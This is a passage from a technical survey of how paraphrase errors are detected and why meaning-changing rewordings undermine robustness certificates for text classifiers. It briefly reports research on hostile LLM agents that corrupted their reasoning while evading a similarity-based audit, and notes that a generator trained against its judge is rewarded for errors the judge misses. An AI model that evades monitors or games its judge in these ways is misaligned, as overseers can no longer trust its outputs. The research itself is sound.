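The same rewriter can therefore have very different per-paraphrase error rates ε on the same texts, depending on what the classifier detects. Lost hedges add nothing to ε for a classifier that finds reports about COPD. For one that finds reports stating a diagnosis, they could raise ε by as much as the share of rewordings that became more certain, which for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 20% after one pass and 40% after five. The actual increase would be smaller, because a change from "may" to "probably" raises certainty without stating a diagnosis, and ordinary reports may contain fewer hedges than Belem and colleagues' sample.

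## How meaning errors are detected automatically

Generators produce rewordings far faster than people can read them, so programs do most of the checking. A detector takes a source x and a rewording y and returns a score, and a filter keeps y if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold lets fewer bad rewordings through but rejects more good ones.

Removing the negation from the running example gives "At least 12 of the 40 patients did respond to amoxicillin within six weeks." The number-comparison test accepts this sentence because it has the same numbers as the source.

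### Cosine similarity of embeddings

Let u be the embedding of the source and v the embedding of the rewording. The score is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ = √(u · u). Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score near 0. The method is cheap and still common. *SMCLM* (2025) uses it to score generated paraphrases, and one verified text filter, the subject of a later section, discards rewordings below 0.6 before doing anything more expensive.

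Cosine similarity can miss a meaning error, as it does with a crude embedding in which each entry counts how often a particular word occurs. The test case contains 14 of the source's 15 words and no others, so its cosine with the source is 14 / √(15 × 14), or 0.97. The sound paraphrase "Within six weeks, no fewer than 12 of the 40 patients had failed to respond to amoxicillin" scores only 0.71, so any threshold that accepts it also accepts the test case, which reverses the source's meaning.

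Modern embeddings account for context and synonyms, which narrows this gap, but some of the bias remains. Lemesle, Chevelu and colleagues (2025), in *Paraphrase Generation Evaluation Powered by an LLM*, tested BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words in the two texts, on several collections of human-labelled pairs. On PAWS, whose pairs share most of their words, sound paraphrases scored 0.94 on average and unsound ones 0.91. The best threshold for that collection classified 64% of pairs correctly, compared with 56% for rejecting every pair. Cosine similarity between whole-sentence embeddings gave very similar results.

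BERTScore also fell as more characters changed, even among correct paraphrases, with correlations between −0.61 and −0.80 across the five collections. A filter based on BERTScore will therefore favor near-copies, as the similarity scores for ParaNMT-50M did.

Xu and Ounis (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found a related limit in groups of LLM agents that judged claims and explained their reasons. Hostile agents copied the majority verdict but corrupted the reasoning. A tenth of the honest explanations had a cosine similarity of about 0.55 or less to the centre of their group (converted from angles), while the corrupted ones typically scored between 0.66 and 0.84. A threshold loose enough to admit the honest texts would therefore admit most of the corrupted ones too.

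Xu and Ounis also tested an audit in which the auditor no longer has the agents' texts, only a compact record that preserves similarity. The auditor has to separate statements that reflect the agreed reasoning from altered ones. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random faithful statement above a random altered one, so chance is 0.5. The AUROC was 0.770 for substituted reasoning, 0.617 for shifts of scope (changes in how widely a claim applies), and 0.741 overall, yet the audit's true-positive rate was only 21%. The result provides little evidence about paraphrase detectors that can read both texts, but the weakness on scope is consistent with the trouble embeddings have with small words such as "all" and "some".

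### Entailment in both directions

Two texts are paraphrases in the logical sense if each entails the other. Instead of proving this, the filter uses a trained entailment model, which estimates the probability that a premise entails a hypothesis. The filter runs the model once with the source as the premise and once with the rewording as the premise, and keeps the rewording only if both probabilities pass the threshold.

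The test case should fail in both directions, because knowing that twelve patients responded does not establish how many did not. Running the model only from source to rewording would catch this error but miss omissions. A two-way check still misses errors that the model misreads, such as a subject paired with the wrong verb. It also rejects sound paraphrases that require a step the model cannot take. For example, "No more than 28 of the 40 patients responded to amoxicillin within six weeks" is equivalent to the source, but the model must subtract 12 from 40 to recognize this.

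SemEval-2024 Task 6, a competition to detect unsupported content in machine-written definitions, translations and paraphrases, provided an early large comparison of detectors. *SmurfCat at SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Rykov, Shishkina et al., 2024) reports the accuracy of the team's methods and of others on the same test data.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best competing system | 85% |
| Vote among several detectors | 82% |
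| Mutual Implication Score (two-way entailment) | 80% |
| SimCSE (sentence embeddings) | 76% |
| BLEURT (learned similarity) | 74% |
| Competition's own baseline | 70% |
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 64% |

The figures pool all three tasks, so the ranking for paraphrases alone may differ. The Mutual Implication Score runs a sentence pair through an entailment model in both orders and passes the combined result to a classifier trained on Quora's question pairs. The classifier may therefore have learned some of the faulty duplicate labels that Le and colleagues found in that dataset. Adding about 108,000 human-labelled PAWS pairs raised its accuracy by only one point.

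The competition counted an output as a hallucination if it did not follow from the reference text, which makes most omissions acceptable. Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025) reused some of its data in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, and their guidelines told annotators to accept a rewording if it kept the overall meaning and only "some minor details are missing". Their example shortens a sentence saying that Stockholm is the Swedish capital and lies on the east coast to one that mentions only the coast. A detector that matches these labels perfectly would still accept "At least 12 patients did not respond to amoxicillin", although it omits the size of the group and the time limit.

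Gogoulou and colleagues built test sets of 119 English and 119 Swedish sentences, each with one acceptable paraphrase and one that the source does not entail. The detector has to pick out the unsupported one. A multilingual entailment model achieved F1 scores of 0.90 in English and 0.92 in Swedish, where 1 is perfect.

Choosing the better of two rewordings is easier than judging one on its own, as a filter must. Suppose a detector scores one source's good rewording 0.6 and its bad one 0.4, and another source's 0.9 and 0.7. The detector ranks both pairs correctly, but no single threshold separates the good rewordings from the bad, because the second source's bad rewording scores higher than the first source's good one.

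The study also sorted the bad rewordings into 11 categories of error, including additions, numbers, names, tense and negation. Error rates varied between categories with no clear pattern, but the samples are too small to reveal much of one. The English set has 14 lost or inserted negations, nine wrong numbers and three wrong genders, so a single mistake changes the rate for negation by 7 percentage points and the rate for gender by 33. Annotators also wrote most of the bad rewordings on request, and a real generator may make subtler mistakes.

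### Questions about both texts

Question answering tests whether a reader could learn the same facts from both texts. A typical version has three steps:

1. A language model writes questions about the source, with answers.
2. A model answers the questions from the rewording alone.
3. A program compares the two sets of answers and reports the share that match.

*Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (2025) applies the idea to translated paragraphs. It prompts a language model to act as an expert teacher and write question-and-answer pairs that verify a translation's accuracy.

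In the test case, whether the error is detected depends on which questions are asked. "How many patients did not respond within six weeks?" has the answer "at least 12" in the source, while the rewording supports only "no more than 28". A weak model might still answer "at least 12" from the rewording because the surrounding words match. Questions about the drug, the size of the group and the time limit have the same answers in both texts, so they cannot reveal the error.

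The running example contains five facts, and the lost "not" changes one of them. If each question tests one fact chosen at random, the probability of missing the error is 0.8³, or 51%, with three questions and 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, with ten. Long documents need many more questions. Questions written only from the source cannot detect added facts, so a thorough check also includes questions written from the rewording and answered from the source. No catch rate seems to have been published for this method on single paraphrases. MTEQA, an earlier metric of this type that relies on key phrases, scores whole translation systems, which is too coarse for filtering individual paraphrases.

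### Translation-quality metrics

COMET, the best-known learned metric for translation, takes the text to translate s, the translation h and a human reference translation r. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes how it works. An encoder turns the three texts into embeddings, and a small network f combines these into a predicted quality score. Training adjusts the network to minimise

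(1/N) Σ (f(enc(sᵢ), enc(hᵢ), enc(rᵢ)) − yᵢ)²,

the average squared gap between its prediction and the human rating yᵢ. Reference-free versions such as COMETKiwi leave out r. To check a paraphrase with one of these, a user can enter the source as the text to translate and the rewording as its translation. The output is a single number that mixes accuracy with fluency, although xCOMET, the version that Kopanov and Atanasova used, also marks the words where it predicts an error.

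Minimising the squared gap between predicted and human ratings helps explain why rare but serious errors can go undetected. Suppose the encoder cannot tell some sound translations from others that have lost a "not". People rate the sound ones 0.9 and the faulty ones 0.2, and 5% are faulty. The prediction that minimises the squared gap is the average, 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865, so the faulty translations get a score close to the 0.9 that people give the sound ones. How often this happens depends on how well the encoder represents negation, and a good encoder may easily detect a missing "not".

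These metrics can also give low scores to legitimate rewording. In *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025), people found edited ChatGPT translations more appealing than COMETKiwi's scores would suggest, probably because the metric gives higher scores to literal renderings with similar words. Appeal depends partly on style, so this is indirect evidence about meaning. But Kopanov and Atanasova also saw low xCOMET scores on largely faithful round-trip translations, and paraphrases can be expected to depart even further from the original wording.

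Legal text is hard to evaluate with any overall score, because changing a single word, such as "shall" to "may", can turn a duty into an option. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) used COMET and a similar metric, MetricX, for legal translation, and also had people evaluate a sample to validate the automatic results. Having people check a sample is sensible wherever a single word can decide the outcome.

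### Language models as judges

The simplest LLM judge receives both texts and a question such as whether they mean the same thing, and writes "yes" or "no". ParaPLUIE, the method that Lemesle, Chevelu and colleagues proposed, reads the model's probabilities for the two words instead of its written answer. If T(x, y) is the prompt with the two texts filled in, the score is the log-likelihood ratio

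log [ p(yes | T(x, y)) / p(no | T(x, y)) ].

A score above zero means that "yes" is more probable than "no". If the model gives "yes" 90% and "no" 10%, the score is log 9, or about 2.2. If the percentages are reversed, it is about −2.2. Zero is a natural threshold, so the user doesn't need labelled data to choose one. The judge in the study was Mistral 7B, a small open model. The most accurate of three prompts included six worked examples, chosen from cases where a plainer prompt had led to mistakes.

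The table compares that prompt at a threshold of zero with BERTScore at the best threshold for each collection. This favors BERTScore because its thresholds are chosen using the correct answers. The second column is also the accuracy of a program that accepts everything.

| Collection | Share of sound pairs | BERTScore | ParaPLUIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences (MRPC) | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| PAWS | 44% | 64% | 75% |
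| Output of an older paraphrase system | 69% | 84% | 90% |
| Pairs handmade to fool metrics | 50% | 57% | 86% |
| Output of Mistral and Llama 2 | 79% | 80% | 79% |

One handmade pair, "He can't take the joke" and "He can't take the joker", differs in meaning but scores as nearly identical on a measure of overlap. BERTScore's best threshold ranged from 0.61 to 0.96 across datasets, so a threshold that suits one dataset can be useless on another. ParaPLUIE's scores correlated only weakly with the number of changed characters, at most 0.25 in absolute value.

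Lemesle, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *-PLUIE*, repeated the comparison on French sentences in which someone had swapped a word for a synonym or for a lookalike with another meaning, the same kind of error as "ampicillin" for "amoxicillin". Only a third of the pairs were true paraphrases. ParaPLUIE with the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 classified 75% of pairs correctly in 3.5 minutes, and the same model's written yes/no answers were 74% correct and took 23 minutes. BERTScore accepted every pair and was right 33% of the time, partly because its threshold was chosen to maximize F1, which favors accepting everything when a score cannot separate the two groups. Rejecting every pair would have been right 66% of the time, only about nine points below the better methods.

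The question in the prompt matters as much as the model. In Gogoulou and colleagues' English test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.37 when the prompt asked which rewording contradicted the source and 0.87 when it asked which one supported it. The 70-billion-parameter version varied less, but its scores still ranged from 0.69 to 0.94 over six prompts, with an average of 0.86. Asking whether a rewording "contradicts" the source is also a poor way to detect meaning errors. The test case doesn't strictly contradict its source, so a judge that answered correctly would accept it. Additions usually don't contradict the source either.

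In English, the small entailment model scored 0.90, higher than the 70-billion-parameter model's average. In Swedish, it scored higher than every LLM with every prompt. The LLMs tested date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably do better but cost more. *Reasoning Before Translation* left out GEMBA-MQM, an LLM-based metric that agrees well with human ratings, because its estimated cost exceeded $3,000.

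### What a filter leaves behind

A detector's accuracy doesn't give the error rate of the texts that it passes, because that also depends on how many were wrong beforehand. Let π be the share of wrong rewordings before filtering, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of good ones that it rejects. The share of wrong rewordings among those that pass is

r = π(1 − c) / [π(1 − c) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

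Suppose 15% of rewordings are wrong, and the filter catches 80% of these and rejects 10% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 rewordings, 150 are wrong and 30 of them pass. Of the 850 good ones, 765 pass. The filter therefore keeps 795, of which 30, or 3.8%, are wrong. It discards 205, of which 85 were good.

The table varies the starting error rate and the catch rate, with f fixed at 10%.

| Wrong before filtering | Filter catches 30% | Filter catches 80% | Filter catches 95% |
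|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 15% | 12.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 25.0% | 8.7% | 2.3% |

Published detection rates vary widely. Among the French pairs, ParaPLUIE caught about 87% of the unsound ones, judging by its precision and recall. But two-thirds of all pairs were unsound, so 34% of those it accepted were still wrong. It also rejected half of the sound pairs. Of the English rewordings by Mistral and Llama 2, 21% were wrong. The few-example prompt caught only about 30% of these errors, and 17% of the rewordings it accepted were still wrong.

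A detector's c and f change with the generator, the kind of text and the threshold. *PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz) reports that paraphrase detectors have trade-offs that a single test collection cannot reveal. A catch rate measured on PAWS or on handmade errors may greatly overstate how many errors the detector catches in a good generator's output, because the errors that remain there are often harder to see.

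The rate r also depends on the standard the annotators applied. If they accepted paraphrases that omit minor details, r excludes those omissions. For a classifier, only errors that change the correct label count towards the per-paraphrase error rate ε, so ε may be well below r if most of the errors included in r are irrelevant to the task.

### Judges that share the generator's blind spots

Adding a second detector can lower r, but only by catching errors that the first one misses. If the second detector has the same catch rate as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first's, r falls from 3.8% to 0.9%. If it misses exactly the same errors, all 30 wrong rewordings pass again while it rejects another 10% of the good ones, and r rises to 4.2%.

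A judge is most likely to miss a generator's errors when the two are the same model or were trained on similar data. A model that treats "top normal in size" as another way to write "normal" may make that change as a generator and approve it as a judge. Training a generator against the judge, as in *Hallucination-R1*, makes this worse by rewarding any error that the judge misses.

Lemesle, Chevelu and colleagues suggest that ParaPLUIE did poorly on LLM rewordings because Mistral had written some of them and also judged them. The scores are consistent with this explanation. Unsound pairs averaged −12.8 in the handmade collection and +4.1 among the LLM rewordings, so the judge tended to accept the LLMs' errors. One of these errors turned a report that trading was "incredibly light", below an "already thin" total from the day before, into a statement that volume was significantly lower than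 usual, omitting the remark about the day before.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. BERTScore and a count of changed characters did no better on these pairs, and neither is an LLM that could share Mistral's biases, so the errors may simply be subtle. Most of the pairs also had only one human label, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be the annotator's. A better test would have two unrelated models each write paraphrases and then judge both sets, to see whether each misses more of its own errors.

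The best-documented filter for LLM output combines different kinds of detector. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, wanted equivalent versions of questions to test whether 13 models answer consistently. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and a program dropped any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. The rest had to pass two checks:

1. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the paraphrase had the same intent and meaning as the original, with no constraints added or removed.
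2. An entailment model had to find entailment in both directions, with a threshold of 0.75.

Five annotators then judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing". They agreed with the filter on 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, 94.6% from MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems), 96.9% from SimpleQA and 98.0% from TruthfulQA, or about 95.4% overall, weighted by the number of pairs. They seem to have judged only paraphrases that had passed the filter. If so, about 4.6% of the filter's output was wrong, and the figures don't show how many good paraphrases it rejected. The 1,072 pairs in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* appear to come from the same annotation, so they are not separate confirmation.

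GPT-4.1-mini judged its own paraphrases, and the entailment model may have caught some errors that GPT-4.1-mini missed. To test for bias towards one model, Faghih and colleagues also required a second judge, either GPT-5 or GPT-5.4-mini, to approve each paraphrase. On GSM8K, this raised agreement with the annotators from 92.4% to about 97.7%, removing roughly two-thirds of the remaining errors. A blind spot in the original judge could explain the improvement, but the newer judges may also just be better at the task.

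This gain can come with the loss of many good paraphrases. With GPT-5 as the second judge, the average number of paraphrases per GSM8K question fell from 8.44 to 7.30, and with GPT-5.4-mini it fell to 4.37, a 48% cut. Annotators judged only about 7.6% of the paraphrases in their sample wrong, so if the sample was representative, at least five out of six of the paraphrases that GPT-5.4-mini rejected were good. The study's main conclusions, that accuracy changes little with wording while answers to individual questions often change, held under all three filters.

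## What a robustness certificate claims when its set contains meaning-changing text

Filters let some bad rewordings through, and these matter most when a researcher uses the output to prove that a classifier is robust.

### The set, the proof and the premise

Let f be a text classifier and x an input. The perturbation set S(x) contains x and the changed versions of x on which f should give the same answer. A robustness certificate for f at x is a proof that

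f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x).

This statement concerns only the answers that f gives, not whether they are right. Correctness depends on a further assumption, the validity premise. If c(x) is the correct label of x, the premise is

c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ in S(x).

When both statements hold and f is right on x, f is right on every member of the set.

Researchers often build the premise into the definition of the set. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, train classifiers on sets that a user defines with rules, such as replacing a word with a synonym or deleting a stop word (a very common word such as "the"). They describe the set as "a set of strings that should receive the same classification by our network", giving paraphrases as an example, and their method assumes that this description holds.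 In one of their examples, deleting a stop word turns "They are at school" into "They are school". Some standard lists of stop words include "not", and with such a list the same rule could delete the negation from the running example, "At least 12 of the 40 patients did not respond to amoxicillin within six weeks."

The same paper scores classifiers by exhaustive accuracy,

(1/n) Σ 1[f(z) = yᵢ for every z in S(xᵢ)],

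where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The label yᵢ belongs to the original text xᵢ, but the formula applies it to every member of the set. Certified accuracy is the same share, except that it counts only inputs for which a verifier has found a proof.

### Three sets from one generator

The simplest perturbation set is a list of K rewordings sampled from a generator. To certify f, a program runs f on the source and on each sample and checks that the answers match. The resulting certificate covers only those K texts.

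A broader set contains everything the generator could produce. Under plain sampling, almost every sequence of words has a probability above zero, so this set would include nearly any text, and only a classifier that always gives the same answer could be certified. To be usable, the set needs a cut-off, such as a minimum probability per word. In the earlier decoding example, a minimum of 5% excludes the wrong drug, which had a probability of 3%, but a minimum of 2% includes it. An error in the set affects the certificate equally whether the generator produces it once in a thousand attempts or every time.

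The last kind of set is a region of embedding space around the samples. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, embed a sentence and its rewordings as points, draw a shape around them, and try to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere inside. The ideal shape would be the convex hull, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Computing it takes on the order of p^(m/2) steps for p points in m dimensions, or about 10¹⁵ steps for ten points in 30 dimensions, and sentence embeddings usually have hundreds. Casadio and colleagues therefore use a box, which needs only the smallest and largest value in each dimension. A point z is in the box if

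minᵢ vᵢⱼ ≤ zⱼ ≤ maxᵢ vᵢⱼ for every dimension j,

where vᵢⱼ is the j-th number in the embedding of text i. A proof for the box also covers unseen paraphrases whose embeddings fall inside it. But it covers every other sentence that falls inside too, whatever that sentence means.

### How one bad sample stretches a box

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, a and b, and the task is to decide whether a text reports treatment failure. The table uses invented positions. Its last two columns give the scores of two simple classifiers, each of which answers "yes" when its score is positive.

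| Text | Position (a, b) | Correct answer | 5.5 − a − b | 10 − a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (2.0, 2.0) | Yes | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Sound rewording 1 | (2.4, 1.8) | Yes | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| Sound rewording 2 | (1.8, 2.3) | Yes | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| Sound rewording 3 | (2.2, 2.5) | Yes | 0.8 | 5.3 |
| Rewording without "not" | (5.0, 4.5) | No | −4.0 | **0.5** |
| All 40 patients recovered within six weeks. | (4.6, 2.1) | No | −1.2 | **3.3** |
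| The hospital treated 40 patients last year. | (2.1, 4.0) | No | −0.6 | **3.9** |

The box around the source and the three sound rewordings runs from 1.8 to 2.4 in a and from 1.8 to 2.5 in b. Adding the rewording without "not" raises its upper limits to 5.0 and 4.5. Its area grows about 21 times, from 0.42 to 8.64, and it now contains the last two sentences, which the generator never wrote. The convex hull would exclude both, since they lie in the corners that the box adds. The effect is much larger in higher dimensions. A bad sample that doubles every side of a 30-dimensional box multiplies its volume by 2³⁰, or about a billion.

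### Why a correct classifier fails certification

Suppose that S(x) contains a text x′ with a different correct label, so that c(x′) ≠ c(x). If f is right on both texts, then f(x′) = c(x′) ≠ c(x) = f(x), and no certificate can exist at x. If f does have a certificate at x and is right on x, then

f(x′) = f(x) = c(x) ≠ c(x′),

and f must be wrong on x′. The theorem itself is still true, because f does give one answer throughout S(x). But with the validity premise false, a constant answer is no longer a correct one.

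In the table, the classifier with score 5.5 − a − b labels all seven texts correctly. Its score never falls below 0.6 in the small box, so a certificate exists there, but it ranges from −4.0 to 1.9 in the stretched box, so no certificate can exist. The classifier with score 10 − a − b has a certificate even in the stretched box, because its score never falls below 0.5, but it labels three of the seven texts incorrectly.

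Casadio and colleagues mention the same problem in a footnote about removing unwanted sentences from a box. For each labelled sentence of another class, their program moves one side of the box just past it, choosing whichever side can move while excluding the fewest wanted sentences. Slight variations of the unwanted sentence may still be in the box, and if the network classifies those correctly, verification cannot succeed.

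A perfect classifier's certified accuracy therefore equals the share of inputs whose sets have no label-changing member. An imperfect classifier can score higher, because the usual formula counts the wrong answer on x′ as correct. Zhang and Sun (2024) make this point about images in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. Their stricter definition of robustness at an input requires the right answer on every neighbour, which is impossible if a neighbour has a different true label. They note that evaluators often don't know the neighbours' true labels and use the original's label instead, so reported certified accuracy can exceed the limit under the stricter definition.

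The reported score still cannot be perfect if the sets of two test inputs with different labels share a text z. Certificates at both inputs would require f(x₁) = f(z) = f(x₂), so f would be wrong on at least one of them. Such overlap can easily occur with text. For example, the sets overlap if a test collection contains both the running example and its version without "not", and the generator drops the "not" from the first.

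Zhang and Sun estimate such a ceiling by treating certified training as training on blurred data, where blurring spreads each image's label to nearby images. They prove that blurring never lowers the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach when some inputs have more than one plausible label. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they estimate a ceiling of 67.49% on certified accuracy. The best certified training reached 53.89% in 2017 and 62.84% in 2023. The ceiling's exact value is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how the images are distributed. The ceiling does not apply to text, but the argument about shared members does, because it uses no property of images.

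### How many inputs have a clean set

Let ε be the per-paraphrase error rate. If S(x) consists of the source and K samples, and errors occur independently, the share of inputs with no label-changing member is

(1 − ε)ᴷ.

If each paraphrase independently has a probability ε = 5% of changing the correct label, a set of K = 20 paraphrases contains no label changes 36% of the time. A classifier that never makes a mistake would therefore have a certified accuracy of 36%.

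| Error rate ε | 5 samples | 20 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 95.1% | 81.8% | 36.6% |
| 5% | 77.4% | 35.8% | 0.6% |
| 15% | 44.4% | 3.9% | Below 0.01% |

To keep the share at 95% with 20 samples, ε must be about 0.26%, or one error in 390 rewordings. Few of the generators and filters described so far have shown error rates that low. Faghih and colleagues' annotators rejected about 7.6% of the filtered paraphrases of GSM8K questions, which averaged 8.44 per question. If those errors were independent, about 51% of the questions would have a fully sound set. This estimate treats changes in meaning as errors, so the share would be higher for a classifier whose labels depend on only some of the details.

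Errors are rarely independent, and clustering raises the share of inputs whose sets contain no meaning errors. If a tenth of the inputs have an error rate of 50% and the rest have none, the average is still 5%, but with 20 samples about 90% of the inputs have a clean set. Duplicates also raise the share, since a repeated rewording adds no new chance of error. However the errors are distributed, an average error rate of ε and K samples per input give a share between 1 − Kε and 1 − ε. For ε = 5% and K = 20, that range is 0% to 95%.

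Clustering helps less for larger sets. As K grows, the share of sets without label-changing errors falls towards the proportion of inputs on which the generator never makes one. For a set that contains everything the generator could produce, the share equals that proportion, which may be close to zero. Most of the errors probably fall on sentences with drug names, exact numbers or negations, which a medical classifier has to handle correctly.

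### A sound verifier and a valid set

A verifier is sound if it never issues a certificate when f changes its answer somewhere in S(x). It is complete if it also finds a certificate whenever one exists. Proving either property doesn't require knowing what any sentence means. But the validity of S(x) depends on language and on the task, and someone has to check it by reading texts.

Verifier errors and paraphrase errors can also differ greatly in size. According to Casadio and colleagues, verifiers that rely on random sampling may return a wrong answer, typically with a probability of 0.01%. A per-paraphrase error rate of 5% is 500 times larger, before counting the number of samples, and a more precise verifier does not reduce it.

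A set can be invalid for one input and too small for another, and the consequences are opposite.

| Fault in the set | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Over-inclusion | The set contains the sentence without "not". | A classifier that labels both texts correctly loses its certificate. |
| Missing paraphrases | The set lacks "No more than 28 of the 40 patients responded to amoxicillin within six weeks." | A classifier can have a certificate and still misclassify this sentence. |

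Missing paraphrases limit what the certificate covers and raise certified accuracy, because a smaller set is easier to pass, but they do not make the premise false. Reducing either fault tends to increase the other, because a stricter filter removes more meaning-changing text but also rejects more sound rewordings. Casadio and colleagues found a similar trade-off with regions drawn at a fixed distance around each sentence, where smaller regions are easier to verify but contain fewer unseen sentences.

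### Excessive invariance in images

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) use the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for an input altered so that its correct label changes but an image classifier's answer does not. They built a network that can run backwards and separated the numbers it uses for its answer from those it ignores. By combining the used numbers from one image with the ignored numbers from another, they produced images that looked like the second image but received exactly the same probabilities over 1,000 classes as the first. A standard network had the same weakness, so the unusual design was not the cause. They suggest that ordinary training rewards a network for finding a few predictive features but not for using the others.

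Training for robustness can make the problem worse. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) describe the extreme case of a classifier that gives every input the same answer. Changing an input never changes the answer, so the classifier is perfectly robust by the usual definition, but it is wrong on every input of any other class.

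Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested a certified classifier of handwritten digits. Its designers proved that at least 87% of test images keep their original, correct label when every pixel changes by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. An automated attack searched for the nearest image of a different digit and moved the original towards it within that limit. A panel of 40 people labelled the results, and an attack succeeded if at least 70% agreed on a new digit. The automated attack succeeded on 37 of 100 images. One of the researchers edited 50 images by hand and succeeded on 88%.

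On the program's 100 images, the certified model gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the proof. It agreed with the human labels on only 63% of those images and on 12% of the handmade ones. Tramèr and colleagues call the proof "mathematically correct" but say it does not establish 87% robust accuracy, because people change their answer on many of the images it covers.

They also compared an undefended network with five models built to be robust, using only images whose human label had changed. For changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, the undefended network matched the new human label on 51% of the images, and the robust models matched it on 8% to 27%. Some of the robust models were not designed for changes that large, so those models' results do not violate their guarantees. Still, every robust model did worse than the undefended one, which supports the argument. The researchers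 used digits, a very simple dataset, because no other dataset had strongly robust models at the time.

### "Obstinate" text classifiers

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) found the same trade-off with text. They call an altered text fickle if the classifier's answer changes but the correct label doesn't, and obstinate if the correct label changes but the classifier's answer doesn't. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, with SAFER, a certified training method that randomly replaces words with synonyms. The tasks were classifying the entailment relation between two sentences (the MNLI collection) and spotting duplicate Quora questions.

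They then attacked the models in two ways. The synonym attack could replace any number of words and succeeded if the answer changed. The antonym attack replaced one word with its opposite and succeeded if the answer stayed the same. The table gives success rates after normal training and after SAFER.

| Model and task | Synonym attack: normal | Synonym attack: SAFER | Antonym attack: normal | Antonym attack: SAFER |
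|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, entailment | 36.6% | 10.6% | 57.5% | 63.3% |
| RoBERTa, entailment | 30.9% | 10.0% | 55.9% | 67.2% |
| BERT, Quora | 21.2% | 4.8% | 44.9% | 50.1% |
| RoBERTa, Quora | 18.9% | 4.9% | 40.5% | 46.1% |

Certified training cut the success of synonym attacks by more than two-thirds and made antonym attacks more successful in all four cases. Accuracy on unaltered text changed by less than two points, so an ordinary test would not reveal these effects. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a "not" instead of using antonyms, the trade-off appeared for the Quora questions but was not significant for entailment.

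An antonym does not always change the correct label, so some of the successful attacks were not real errors. That should inflate all the antonym figures but matters less for the comparison between training methods. The way SAFER's synonym sets were built may explain part of the effect. Each set contained a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and word embeddings often place opposites close together because they occur in similar sentences. Some of the "synonyms" may therefore have taught the classifier to ignore a real difference in meaning. Chen and colleagues also trained models on both kinds of example. For BERT on entailment, this brought antonym attacks down to 34% and left synonym attacks at 26%.

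### Embedding distance as a definition of meaning

A certificate needs an exact set, and an embedding threshold supplies one without any human judgment. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, study financial sentiment classifiers and define the neighbourhood of a text x as

N(x) = {x′ : ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖ ≤ η},

where e is a separate embedding model, η is the permitted distance, and every embedding has length 1. From this they derive a condition under which no small rewording changes the classifier's answer. Let γ be the distance from x to the classifier's decision boundary, measured in the classifier's own embedding. Let λ be the largest possible ratio between the squared movement in that embedding and the squared movement in e. To a first approximation, no text in the neighbourhood can change the answer if

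γ > η√λ.

With η = 0.26 and λ = 4, for example, the text must be more than 0.52 from the boundary.

The condition treats paraphrasing as a smooth movement, which Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari present as a local approximation, not a fact about language. They also point out that in a test of a finite number of rewordings, finding one that changes the answer proves that such a rewording exists, but finding none is conclusive only if the candidates cover the neighbourhood closely enough.

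Neither result shows that the texts in N(x) mean the same as x. For embeddings of length 1, a maximum distance is equivalent to a minimum cosine similarity, so defining N(x) by distance has the same weakness as a cosine filter. A neighbourhood wide enough to include an unusual but accurate paraphrase may also include a copy of x with "not" removed, and a classifier that correctly changes its answer on that text would then count as vulnerable.

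A perfect threshold would need what Tramèr and colleagues call an aligned distance, under which every text with the same label as x is closer to x than every text with a different label. They prove that constructing such a distance is at least as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone who had one could classify every text correctly by keeping one labelled example of each class and giving each new text the label of its nearest example. A particular set does not need an aligned distance, since a small enough η may exclude every label-changing text near x. But when the distance is not aligned, an η that small can also exclude sound rewordings.

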